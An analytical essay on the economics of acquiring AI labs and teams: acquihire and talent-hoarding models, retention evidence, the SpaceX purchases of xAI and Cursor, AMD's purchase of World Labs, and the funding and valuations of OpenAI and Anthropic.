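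Coyle and Polsky predicted that it would become customary for investors to get their money back and for the engineers to take most of the rest of the price. Adept's investors and Inflection's later investors did roughly get their money back.

A buyer may also want to keep a team intact, as Selby and Mayer argued in 2013. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, gives two reasons. First, colleagues who have worked together for years complement one another, and studies of startup founders and inventors have found that a group does worse for a long time after losing a member. Second, outsiders can't easily tell who deserves credit for joint work. A company that makes offers to three of a startup's ten engineers may pick the wrong three, but if it buys the startup, it gets all ten and can find out later who the strongest are. Assigning credit is a problem at frontier labs, where hundreds of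 people can contribute to a single model.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues are not persuaded that this explains acquihires. They point out that buyers break up more than a fifth of the teams they acquire, and that companies often hire whole teams directly. Meta did this on a small scale when it hired three colleagues together from OpenAI's Zurich office.

### Buying out the other employer

Bar-Isaac and colleagues (2025) offer a less benign explanation. Before the acquisition, the startup and the buyer compete for the startup's employees. Buying the startup ends that competition and gives the buyer *monopsony power*, the power to pay workers less because they have few other employers to choose from.

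Suppose an engineer's work is worth 20 to the startup and would be worth 35 to the buyer. She enjoys the startup enough to give up 8 in pay to stay there, and the lowest wage anyone can pay her is 5. If the buyer tries to hire her directly, the startup will offer up to 20 to keep her. The buyer then has to pay 28 to match that offer and make up for the enjoyment she would lose, so it gains only 7.

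If the buyer acquires the startup first, the owners will accept 15, which is what the engineer produces for them minus her wage of 5. The buyer can then keep her wage at 5 because no one else is bidding for her. It pays 20 in total instead of 28 and gains 15, while the engineer gets 5 instead of 28.

The purchase can also move her to a less valuable job. Suppose she would produce only 25 at the buyer. Hiring her directly for 28 would lose money, so she would stay at the startup. But buying the startup still costs only 20 in all, so the buyer gains 5. Her job at the startup was worth 28, counting her enjoyment of it, so the move destroys 3 of value.

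Direct hiring can still be cheaper, because a buyer of the company pays for every employee, including those it can't use. For a startup with ten engineers like the first one, acquisition is the better choice only if the buyer can use at least seven of them. Google took only a minority of the staff at Character.AI and Windsurf, so on this reasoning it was right not to buy either company. Microsoft took nearly everyone from Inflection, so an acquisition would have made more sense there if merger review had not been a concern.

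The same economists extended their argument to license-and-hire deals in *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (PYMNTS, 2025). A large payment to a startup's investors can also remove the employees' main alternative employer, even though the startup still formally exists.

This theory probably fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers. It assumes that few employers can make full use of a worker's talent, but by 2025 several rich labs were competing for the same researchers. Meta reportedly offered $100 million or more, which an employer without rivals would have little reason to do. Founders can usually protect themselves too, because nobody can sell the company without them. In the model, shares help an ordinary employee only if they come with some control over the sale.

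Incumbents have also held down pay without buying companies. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit one another's employees, and they later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over it. If today's labs made a similar agreement, researchers would lose far more than they do from acquihires.

### Hoarding talent

Benkert and colleagues ask whether a company might buy a team it can't use well in order to keep it from a competitor. In their model, two companies compete in one market, and a startup works in an unrelated one, so buying it can't remove a competitor. Each company is either a good or a poor match for the startup's team, and only that company knows which. One company discovers the startup first and can make an offer. If it doesn't buy, the other company gets a chance.

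Suppose each company earns 100 and the startup earns 20. A well-matched buyer would earn 130 and leave its rival with 70. A poorly matched buyer would earn 110 and leave its rival with 90. The startup accepts any price of at least 20. If the first company is a poor match, these are the possible results after paying for the startup:

| What happens | First company | Rival | Startup's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
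| Nobody buys | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| First company buys | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Well-matched rival buys | 70 | 110 | 20 |

Taken alone, the purchase loses the first company 10, because it pays 20 for a team that adds only 10. But if the company waits, a well-matched rival will buy the team and leave it with 70. A poorly matched rival won't buy, since it has nobody left to preempt, and the first company will keep 100. If the chance of a well-matched rival is one half, the first company can expect 85 from waiting and 90 from buying, so it buys.

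Waiting is worth 100 minus 30 times the chance that the rival is well matched, and buying is worth 90, so the first company buys whenever that chance exceeds one third. This matches the general formula that Benkert and colleagues prove. The team adds 10 to its new employer's earnings, although it earned 20 on its own and could have added 30 at the rival.

Patents don't cause the same waste, because a company that buys a patent it can't use well can license it to the rival for a profit, but it can't sell a researcher. Being able to resell the startup's technology may even encourage companies to hoard researchers, because the resale recovers part of the acquisition price.

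Hoarding becomes less attractive under several conditions:

- The startup bargains well. A startup that could get 30 from a well-matched rival will demand more from the first company too. If the startup can capture the whole gain from any sale, the first company buys only when the chance of a well-matched rival is at least one half.
- Both companies know about the startup and bid at the same time. In the example each would pay up to 40, so either could win. In most standard models the better match wins.
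- The rival may not exist yet. If there is an even chance that it will appear, and the team still adds 10 when it doesn't, the threshold doubles to two thirds. If the chance is one third or less, hoarding never pays.
- There are many competitors. Each then has less to lose when another company gets the team, although hoarding can become more common when the number of companies rises from two to three.

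A dominant company has more to lose and so more reason to hoard researchers. A minority stake can serve the same purpose more cheaply if it gives the investor some power to block a sale. Meta's stake in Scale was non-voting, so this motive doesn't explain the deal well.

Benkert and colleagues expect their model to apply mainly to young, obscure startups. Such purchases are common. From 2010 to 2019, more than half of the companies that the five largest American technology companies bought in smaller, unreported deals had fewer than ten employees. A famous lab attracts several bidders, as DeepMind did, and can make them compete. Hoarding is therefore more plausible for a ten-person team with a clever training method than for Anthropic. AI researchers can resign if a company buys their startup and then wastes their time.

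### How long acquired employees stay

The best evidence on whether acquired employees stay comes from Ng and Stuart (2022), *Acquired employees versus hired employees*. The study combined more than 30 million résumés with two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies, and matched each acquired employee with a similar person the same buyer had hired directly that year. The acquired employees stayed 1.75 years on average and the direct hires 3.1, according to figures that Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite from the study. The gap was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departure rates were highest in executive, technical, business development and sales jobs.

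In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart suggests two reasons why employees leave after their startup is bought. People who chose to work for a startup may not like a large company, and the sale may have given them enough money to leave.

Kim used US Census Bureau records covering 3,700 high-tech startups bought from 1990 to 2011. Kim compared 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired in the same years, and also checked the results on workers matched by earnings, age and gender. By the year after the deal, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The difference shrank later, probably because those who disliked the new employer had already gone. High earners were especially likely to leave.

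Kim thinks choice explains much of the difference. Regular hires decided to join the buyer, while most acquired workers learned about the deal when it was done. The records don't separate resignations from dismissals, but mass dismissals are unlikely to be the main cause. Kim counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and the acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as the regular hires who left. Some of those who leave found startups, and Kim showed in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2022) that acquisitions substantially increase the rate at which employees start companies.

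A smaller study found higher retention. Chatterji and Patro, as summarized by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, identified 98 technology acquihires from 2009 to 2013 and found that 90% of the workers stayed for more than a year. These deals brought in about six people each, so the buyer presumably wanted nearly all of them and gave them good reasons to stay. Kim's sample includes acquisitions of every kind, and many buyers wanted a product or customers. So a buyer can probably keep a small team through the first year. But Chatterji and Patro's study has no comparison group and provides little evidence about the third or fourth year.

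People can also stay but accomplish less. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 biotechnology acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. It compared inventors whose companies had been bought with those whose companies would be bought later. This is a better comparison than with inventors at companies that were never bought, since those companies may differ in many ways.

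Verginer and colleagues found that an acquisition raised the share of inventors who had left over five years by 13.5 percentage points. They also report a 35% fall in patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, but the estimate is a change of 0.35 in logarithms, so the fall is closer to 30%. The drop was larger for inventors who stayed than for those who left. But inventors whose earlier patents overlapped most with the buyer's work were more likely to stay, and they became more productive.

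Patents are an imperfect way to track people, because an inventor who becomes a manager and stops filing looks like one who has left, and a buyer may keep good ideas secret instead of patenting them. Still, the fall in productivity suggests that counting the people who remain can make an acquisition look better than it was.

### How far this applies to AI labs

None of these studies is about frontier labs, and the biotechnology and Census samples end before Google bought DeepMind. Kim also left out founders, who are often the people an AI buyer wants most. AI researchers could be more likely to stay than the employees in these samples, because those who want to train very large models may welcome a rich owner, and a lab's work usually overlaps with the buyer's. But they could also be less likely to stay, because they are senior and highly educated, like the people who left fastest in Ng and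 Stuart's data, and they can get better offers.

Noam Shazeer stayed at Google for 22 months after the Character.AI deal, and David Luan left Amazon after a similar time. Both stays were close to Ng and Stuart's average of 21 months, but these cases are well known partly because the two men left. Mustafa Suleyman, by contrast, was still at Microsoft more than two and a half years after the Inflection deal, and Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind for more than twelve years.

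Employees who were hired directly leave too. Jeff Dean joined Google in 1999, not through an acquisition, and John Jumper joined DeepMind several years after Google bought it. A buyer should therefore compare the risk of losing an acquired team with the risk of losing the people it would have hired instead.

Few figures exist for retention at the leading labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The estimates are based on public career profiles and predate Meta's recruiting campaign and the departures from Google in 2026. They show that a lab inside an incumbent can keep people about as well as an independent one. But most of DeepMind's employees joined after Google bought it in 2014, so the estimates don't measure how well Google kept the original team.

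### What lets AI researchers leave

Many companies ask employees to sign a *noncompete agreement*, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California's courts won't enforce most of them. A state law from 1872 voids contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, and since 2024 the state has applied the rule to agreements signed elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so their researchers can quit and join a competitor immediately, although trade secret law still forbids them to take code or confidential documents.

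Legal limits on noncompete agreements make an exception for owners who sell their business, who can promise not to compete with the buyer. This is a legal reason to buy a whole company instead of hiring its people. The exception helps with founders who own a large share, but most researchers own too little for it to be much use.

Researchers elsewhere can face stricter rules. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompetes of up to a year for some researchers in Britain, and paid them while they waited. In a year, much of what they know about training models can become outdated. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

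Freedom to leave matters more when a researcher has other employers to go to. Luke Metz worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and MediaPost reported that he had moved to Meta by August.

Famous researchers can also start their own labs. Dean left Google in August 2026, and by early December his company, Discovery Loop, which wants to use AI to speed up scientific progress, had hired 43 people and raised $1.2 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest that credits the Financial Times. This was a seed round, normally a startup's first and smallest, and it came to about $28 million per employee. The $1.2 billion is nearly twice what Google probably paid for DeepMind.

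DeepMind's founders needed a rich owner in 2014, but a researcher of Dean's reputation no longer does, at least for the first few years. Computing power may also be getting easier to obtain, since the same digest cites a report in The Information that rental prices for AI chips were falling. Discovery Loop may eventually need a large partner, because $1.2 billion won't pay for a data center like Meta's Prometheus. Most researchers can't raise nearly that much, but the few who can are the ones a buyer has to worry about most.

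### What a buyer can do

Buyers usually spread part of the payment over three or four years, so that people who leave early lose shares or cash. This delays departures, but a competitor can offer to replace whatever a researcher would lose. Some people leave even when it means giving up the money. After Facebook bought WhatsApp, the app's two founders left over disagreements about privacy and gave up hundreds of millions of dollars.

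Retention also depends on how the buyer treats the team. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) found that acquired workers left at rates closer to those of regular hires when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the startup separate. *Acqui-hires* (Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim) found that founders tended to leave early when the buyer integrated their team in a way that didn't suit the team's expertise, for example by dispersing a team whose know-how was disruptive. Kim's earlier paper suggests that companies get better at keeping people as they make more acquisitions.

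Google kept DeepMind separate under its original leader for nine years, which is consistent with what this evidence suggests a buyer should do, until it needed both of its labs to build Gemini. A company that buys a lab to build a frontier model will usually face the same conflict between keeping the lab separate and combining it with its other teams. It will face this conflict sooner than Google did, because it can't wait nine years.

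A buyer can at least allow for departures in the price. Suppose it pays $10 million per employee, about what Google paid for DeepMind. If employees stay for 3.1 years on average, the purchase adds $3.2 million to the cost of each year of an employee's work, before salary. If they stay for 1.75 years, it adds $5.7 million.

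## SpaceX and AMD: purchases by companies trying to catch up

In 2026 two companies made large AI purchases and paid entirely in their own shares. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI lab xAI and then Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, bought World Labs, a research lab that builds models of three-dimensional scenes.

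### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It hired researchers from established labs and built data centers unusually fast. The first chips at its Colossus data center, in a former factory in Memphis, were running after 122 days, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed before listing its shares. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 first on its index. With enough money, a new lab had reached the frontier in a little over two years without buying another lab.

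xAI's costs kept rising. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired it in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At those values, xAI's owners got 20% of the combined company. *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (Singh, 2026) gives the companies' previous valuations as about $800 billion and $230 billion, which would have given xAI's owners about 22%. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid for xAI.

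SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on data centers and other capital in 2025, four times its revenue, according to figures compiled by the investor Tunguz. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that it spent another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and ICT Business puts the second quarter at $15.8 billion. Spending in those two quarters was more than the $20 billion that xAI had raised from investors in January.

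Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which was also far too little. More importantly, SpaceX had a business whose shares the public wanted to buy. For its June stock-market listing, it offered 555.6 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion. An independent xAI could probably have raised more money too, but investors might have demanded much better terms from a lab that was falling behind.

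Musk gave a different reason for the merger, saying that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale", as quoted in ICT Business' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. SpaceX has so far trained Grok on the ground, but it wants to put data centers in orbit. It warns in its filing that the idea may never be commercially viable.

By the spring of 2026, SpaceX had more computing power than it needed for Grok. In May it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. SpaceX said it still had enough capacity for its own models. Compute had been xAI's great strength, and a lack of it was evidently no longer what kept Grok behind Claude.

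### A right to buy Cursor

Programmers use Cursor to write and change software with AI models from several labs. On April 19, 2026, SpaceX and Cursor signed two agreements. Under the first, SpaceX gave Cursor computing power, and the companies would improve Grok together and possibly develop new models. The second gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion for services.

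Investors call such a right a *call option*. Here are SpaceX's possible gains and losses, in billions of dollars, depending on how much owning Cursor is worth to it. These figures exclude the benefits of the joint work, which SpaceX would have received either way.

| Value of owning Cursor | Result if SpaceX buys for 60 | Result if SpaceX pays 10 and walks away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
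| 70 | Gain of 10 | Loss of 10 | Buy |
| 55 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 | Buy |
| 40 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 10 | Walk away |

SpaceX had to pay at least $10 billion either way, so buying Cursor for $60 billion cost only $50 billion more than walking away. Buying made sense even if Cursor was worth somewhat less than the full price. Fortune (2026) said the cancellation payment made the purchase highly likely. After the listing, SpaceX would also have had to make that payment in cash, but it could buy Cursor without using any cash.

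In return for this commitment, SpaceX could work with Cursor's team before deciding whether to buy the company. That partly solves Arrow's problem of judging knowledge before buying it. According to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, the option was also exclusive, so no other company could buy Cursor in the meantime. Cursor got computing power immediately and would receive a large payment if SpaceX decided not to buy it.

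SpaceX used the option in June, days after its listing. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, describes a binding agreement that still needed regulatory approval because SpaceX was buying all of Cursor, not just hiring its leaders. The purchase closed on August 14.

### Paying in highly valued shares

The agreement fixed Cursor's price in dollars but not in shares. SpaceX would set the number of shares by dividing $60 billion by its average share price over the seven trading days before closing. At $135 a share, it would issue 444 million shares, four-fifths as many as it offered in its listing. At $270, it would issue 222 million. A higher share price before closing therefore meant less dilution for SpaceX's existing shareholders. After closing, Cursor's owners took on the risk that their new shares would lose value.

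SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion when it disclosed the option, Reuters reported. Cursor's $60 billion price was about 3.4% of that. The true cost depends on whether SpaceX's shares were worth their market price. If they were worth half as much, SpaceX's shareholders gave up about $30 billion. If the shares were undervalued, the shareholders gave up more than $60 billion.

High share prices also make it easier to build, because a company can sell shares and spend the money on research. But SpaceX had just offered investors $75 billion of new shares and might have struggled to sell another $60 billion. Cursor's owners accepted shares directly as payment. A company can use highly valued shares to acquire a team, a product and data all at once, but it usually has to pay for chips and electricity in cash. SpaceX already had the chips, so shares were a particularly convenient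 way to pay for what it lacked.

The price is therefore weaker evidence of Cursor's value than a $60 billion cash payment would have been. It is also somewhat circular, because investors' hopes for Grok supported the value of the shares SpaceX used to buy Cursor, which might help Grok fulfill those hopes. SpaceX said in its listing documents that most of its value would come from AI, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

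### What each side lacked

Cursor had customers and had begun to train its own Composer models, but it lacked the compute to train models as large as the leading labs'. It bought access to those labs' models instead, even though OpenAI and Anthropic sold competing coding tools. Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

SpaceX's AI division, now called SpaceXAI, had the chips but was weak in coding. In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), Franco Granda, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, called the Cursor deal "an admission that xAI is behind." SpaceX did not put it that way, but its filing makes clear that it wanted Cursor's access to programmers and records of how they work.

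Those records include what programmers ask for, how they decide to organize a program and how they revise the model's code. They can also show whether a programmer kept the code or threw it away. A lab can turn some of the records into programming exercises with checkable answers. SpaceX already had a vast supply of posts from X, but those posts rarely show how to repair a large program.

SpaceX could have collected such data by building a popular coding tool itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. But it would have had to persuade programmers to switch to a tool whose model was worse than its competitors' models. Buying Cursor avoided this problem because Cursor already had customers, who were using it with other labs' models.

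### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8, 80 days after the two companies signed their April agreements. It was SpaceX's largest model to date, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Constantin (2026) reported on the day of the release that the companies intended it to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By early August, Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models.

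Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. According to Autobound (2026), a software vendor's account of the deal, the document published with the model says that SpaceXAI trained it on anonymized data from Cursor. If so, SpaceX took at most four months to start using the data it had wanted.

Grok 4.5 probably put SpaceXAI in the leading group on Artificial Analysis' index in July, but no Grok model was among the top three in November. The combined company had quickly produced competitive models but had not regained the first place that xAI held in July 2025.

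Cursor can't have been responsible for most of Grok 4.5. A lab normally needs months to prepare and train a model of that size, so xAI must have begun well before April. Cursor's data and engineers could have helped more in the later stages of training. The results don't show how much that help improved Grok.

SpaceX also released Grok 4.5 five weeks before it owned Cursor and Grok 4.6 two days before, so the contract had been enough to produce both models. The purchase should therefore be judged by what SpaceX got for the other $50 billion. It got permanent control of the team, the product and future data, and it prevented competitors from buying them. Cursor might also have shared less with SpaceX if it had not expected to be acquired.

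Before the merger, some Cursor employees who owned shares signed "revest agreements", which usually penalize people for leaving early. SpaceX has owned Cursor for less than four months, so it is too early to judge whether the agreements work. xAI had more trouble keeping its founders. Six of the original twelve had left by mid-February 2026. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left about a week after xAI merged with SpaceX, but the other four left before the merger, so it can't explain most of the departures.

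### When a supplier is also a competitor

Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI models. SpaceX put that advantage at risk by buying Cursor. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12, citing earlier contract disputes with Musk's companies. Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May.

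OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it agreed to keep its models in the tool. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement sets stricter limits on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI presumably wants to prevent SpaceX from training Grok on the answers OpenAI's models give to Cursor's customers.

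That week SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the tool kept the software that had made it popular, which lets a model read files, run programs and carry out long tasks. SpaceX now has to decide how strongly to favor its own model. If it pushes customers toward Grok before Grok is good enough, they can move to another tool, and SpaceX will lose the data and revenue they provide. Meta's investment in Scale AI had caused a similar problem.

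### AMD buys World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, co-founded World Labs in 2024. Its first product, Marble, makes 3D scenes from text, images and other material. In September 2026 the lab released Atlas, a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Such models could let robots practice in simulated environments, but World Labs was not among the leading makers of general-purpose models.

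AMD and World Labs began working together in 2025 to train and run the lab's models on AMD chips, and AMD invested in the lab in February 2026, according to *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (McCallion, 2026). On September 28 AMD agreed to buy the whole lab for $8.2 billion in shares, and the purchase closed on November 16. Like SpaceX, AMD could work with the team before buying it, but AMD did not have to promise billions of dollars in case it decided not to buy.

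Li became AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Two other leaders of the lab, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, are to continue leading the team with her. World Labs (2026) said it wanted to work at a larger scale and get "closer to the hardware", and promised to develop widely accessible open models with AMD.

AMD wants the lab mainly to help it design better chips and systems. The researchers will continue their own work on models and also advise AMD's engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Su said AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together". Chip designers have to guess years ahead about things like how much memory future models will need and how quickly chips will have to exchange data. Researchers developing those models can improve these guesses. They can also find faults in AMD's software by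 using it every day.

Google gained from a similar arrangement when its chip designers worked alongside Google Brain. Nvidia, AMD's main competitor, has long had its own AI researchers, so AMD is buying a capability that Nvidia largely built. Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expects the purchase to narrow Nvidia's lead only a little.

AMD might have got much of this advice without the purchase, because it was already a partner of World Labs and an investor in it. As the owner, AMD can show the researchers confidential chip designs more freely and ask them to spend time on its problems. But the lab specializes in spatial models, which may not need the same hardware as the language models that most of AMD's largest customers run. Designing a chip takes several years, so the lab can influence AMD's software long before anyone can tell whether it has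 improved the hardware.

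## OpenAI and Anthropic: labs that were not bought

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026. Both labs began without a product, a data center or a rich parent company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and seven people who had worked there founded Anthropic in 2021. Some forecasters expected larger companies to absorb labs like these, and at least three times someone proposed a purchase or a merger.

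### The 2018 plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla

OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017. DeepMind lost more than ten times as much that year, and Google covered the loss. OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise more money, but they fell out over who would run it. Elon Musk, their largest donor, wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. That September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that this arrangement could give one person absolute control over AGI.

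Musk then proposed Tesla as OpenAI's parent. Emails that became public through his later lawsuits against OpenAI show that the idea came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla to run its AI work. Karpathy thought OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google as a nonprofit. He argued that within Tesla, OpenAI's researchers could help build self-driving cars sooner, and Tesla's growth would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the suggestion and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

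The other founders had already refused to give Musk control, and joining Tesla would have given it to him anyway. Tesla was also a doubtful source of money, since it had lost almost $2 billion in 2017 and was struggling to produce its Model 3. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that the lab needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He was right about the scale, but seven months later Microsoft promised the first billion without taking control.

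### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the directors asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he would take Altman's job. They also discussed merging the two labs. Amodei turned down both ideas, according to news reports that week. Sutskever, then a director, later testified that he had opposed a merger, that other directors were more open to it, and that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

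Competing claims on the merged lab may have been one obstacle. Amazon and Google had just agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so three competing incumbents would have had a stake in the result. Most of OpenAI's staff were also threatening to leave for Microsoft, so Anthropic might have taken over an organization with a famous product and few researchers.

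A merger would have put much of the world's best AI talent under one management, but it would not have brought either lab under an incumbent's ownership. The idea also shows how little a lab's price can matter in a crisis, because OpenAI's directors were considering handing the leadership to Anthropic even though investors valued OpenAI several times as highly.

### Musk's bid of February 2025

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

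Musk's bid was possible because control of OpenAI and most of its economic value belonged to different people. The nonprofit chose the board, but Microsoft, employees and other investors had claims on most of the value. Within two months of the bid, investors valued the whole company at $300 billion. Musk had offered about a third of that for the part that carried control.

At the time, OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control and compensate the nonprofit. A charity that gives up an asset should receive a fair price for it, and state attorneys general can step in if it does not. Musk's offer made any price below $97.4 billion harder to defend. He said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped its plan, so the bid was probably at least partly an attempt to obstruct a competitor of xAI, his own lab. In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would stay in control,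 and in October the nonprofit received 26% of the restructured company, worth about $130 billion.

If an ordinary company's board refuses an offer, the bidder can appeal to the shareholders, who may replace the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk could not do this when its board refused his offer.

### How the labs paid for compute

Neither lab needed to own data centers at first, because both could rent them. The companies that rented them out often funded the labs too.

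*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. Investors had to cover most of the difference. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised another $110 billion, some of it conditional. Because OpenAI used to depend on Microsoft, it still owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) lists among the lab's main weaknesses. On sales of $70 billion a year, that comes to $14 billion, until the payments reach their cap.

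Anthropic spread its financing among several incumbents. Amazon has invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. In April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion more, but Fortune (2026) reports that $30 billion depended on Anthropic meeting milestones.

Much of this money goes back to the investors. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, about six times what Amazon has invested. The cloud companies also sell Claude to their customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

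Customers now pay for a growing share of the computing. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. He also calculates that the lab had raised $141 billion, and still had $131 billion of it, before it sold shares to the public. With that much cash, Anthropic does not have to sell itself to cover next year's costs.

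Anthropic's obligations are much larger than its cash, however. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, reports computing commitments of nearly $900 billion. That is roughly eleven years of revenue at the end-of-October rate of about $81 billion a year. The rate had risen by $10 billion in a month, and if anything like that growth continues, the commitments will be manageable. If growth stalls, Anthropic may have to renegotiate them, and its suppliers, several of which are also shareholders, would have far more bargaining power than they do now.

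### What the labs are worth

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed that day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

That figure apparently excludes stock options and restricted shares, most of which a buyer would also have to pay for. Dina reports that a share price of $78 implied a valuation of about $1.4 trillion with them and closer to $1 trillion without. At $97 a share, the valuation including them is about $1.7 trillion.

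OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has not gone ahead. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September investors offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By October it was trying to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, with revenue approaching $70 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*).

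| Approximate date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $29 billion | $4 billion |
| Early 2024 | $86 billion | $18 billion |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $62 billion |
| September–October 2025 | $500 billion | $183 billion |
| February–March 2026 | $852 billion | $380 billion |
| October–November 2026 | $1.4 trillion (sought) | $1.3 trillion |

All the figures except the last one for Anthropic come from private deals, in which a few investors buy a small part of a company on special terms. These figures are a rough guide to what a buyer would have had to pay for the whole company.

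### Who could afford them

The next table compares Anthropic's $1.3 trillion with the resources of five possible buyers. Their market values and cash (including securities they could sell) are from the end of 2025. Capital spending is for the 2025 financial year, which ended in June for Microsoft and in September for Apple.

| Possible buyer | Market value | Cash | Yearly capital spending | Anthropic's price compared with these |
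|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $4.0 trillion | $145 billion | $13 billion | 33% of market value, 9 times cash, 100 years of spending |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | $127 billion | $91 billion | 34%, 10 times, 14 years |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | $90 billion | $65 billion | 36%, 14 times, 20 years |
| Amazon | $2.5 trillion | $123 billion | $131 billion | 52%, 11 times, 10 years |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion | $82 billion | $72 billion | 76%, 16 times, 18 years |

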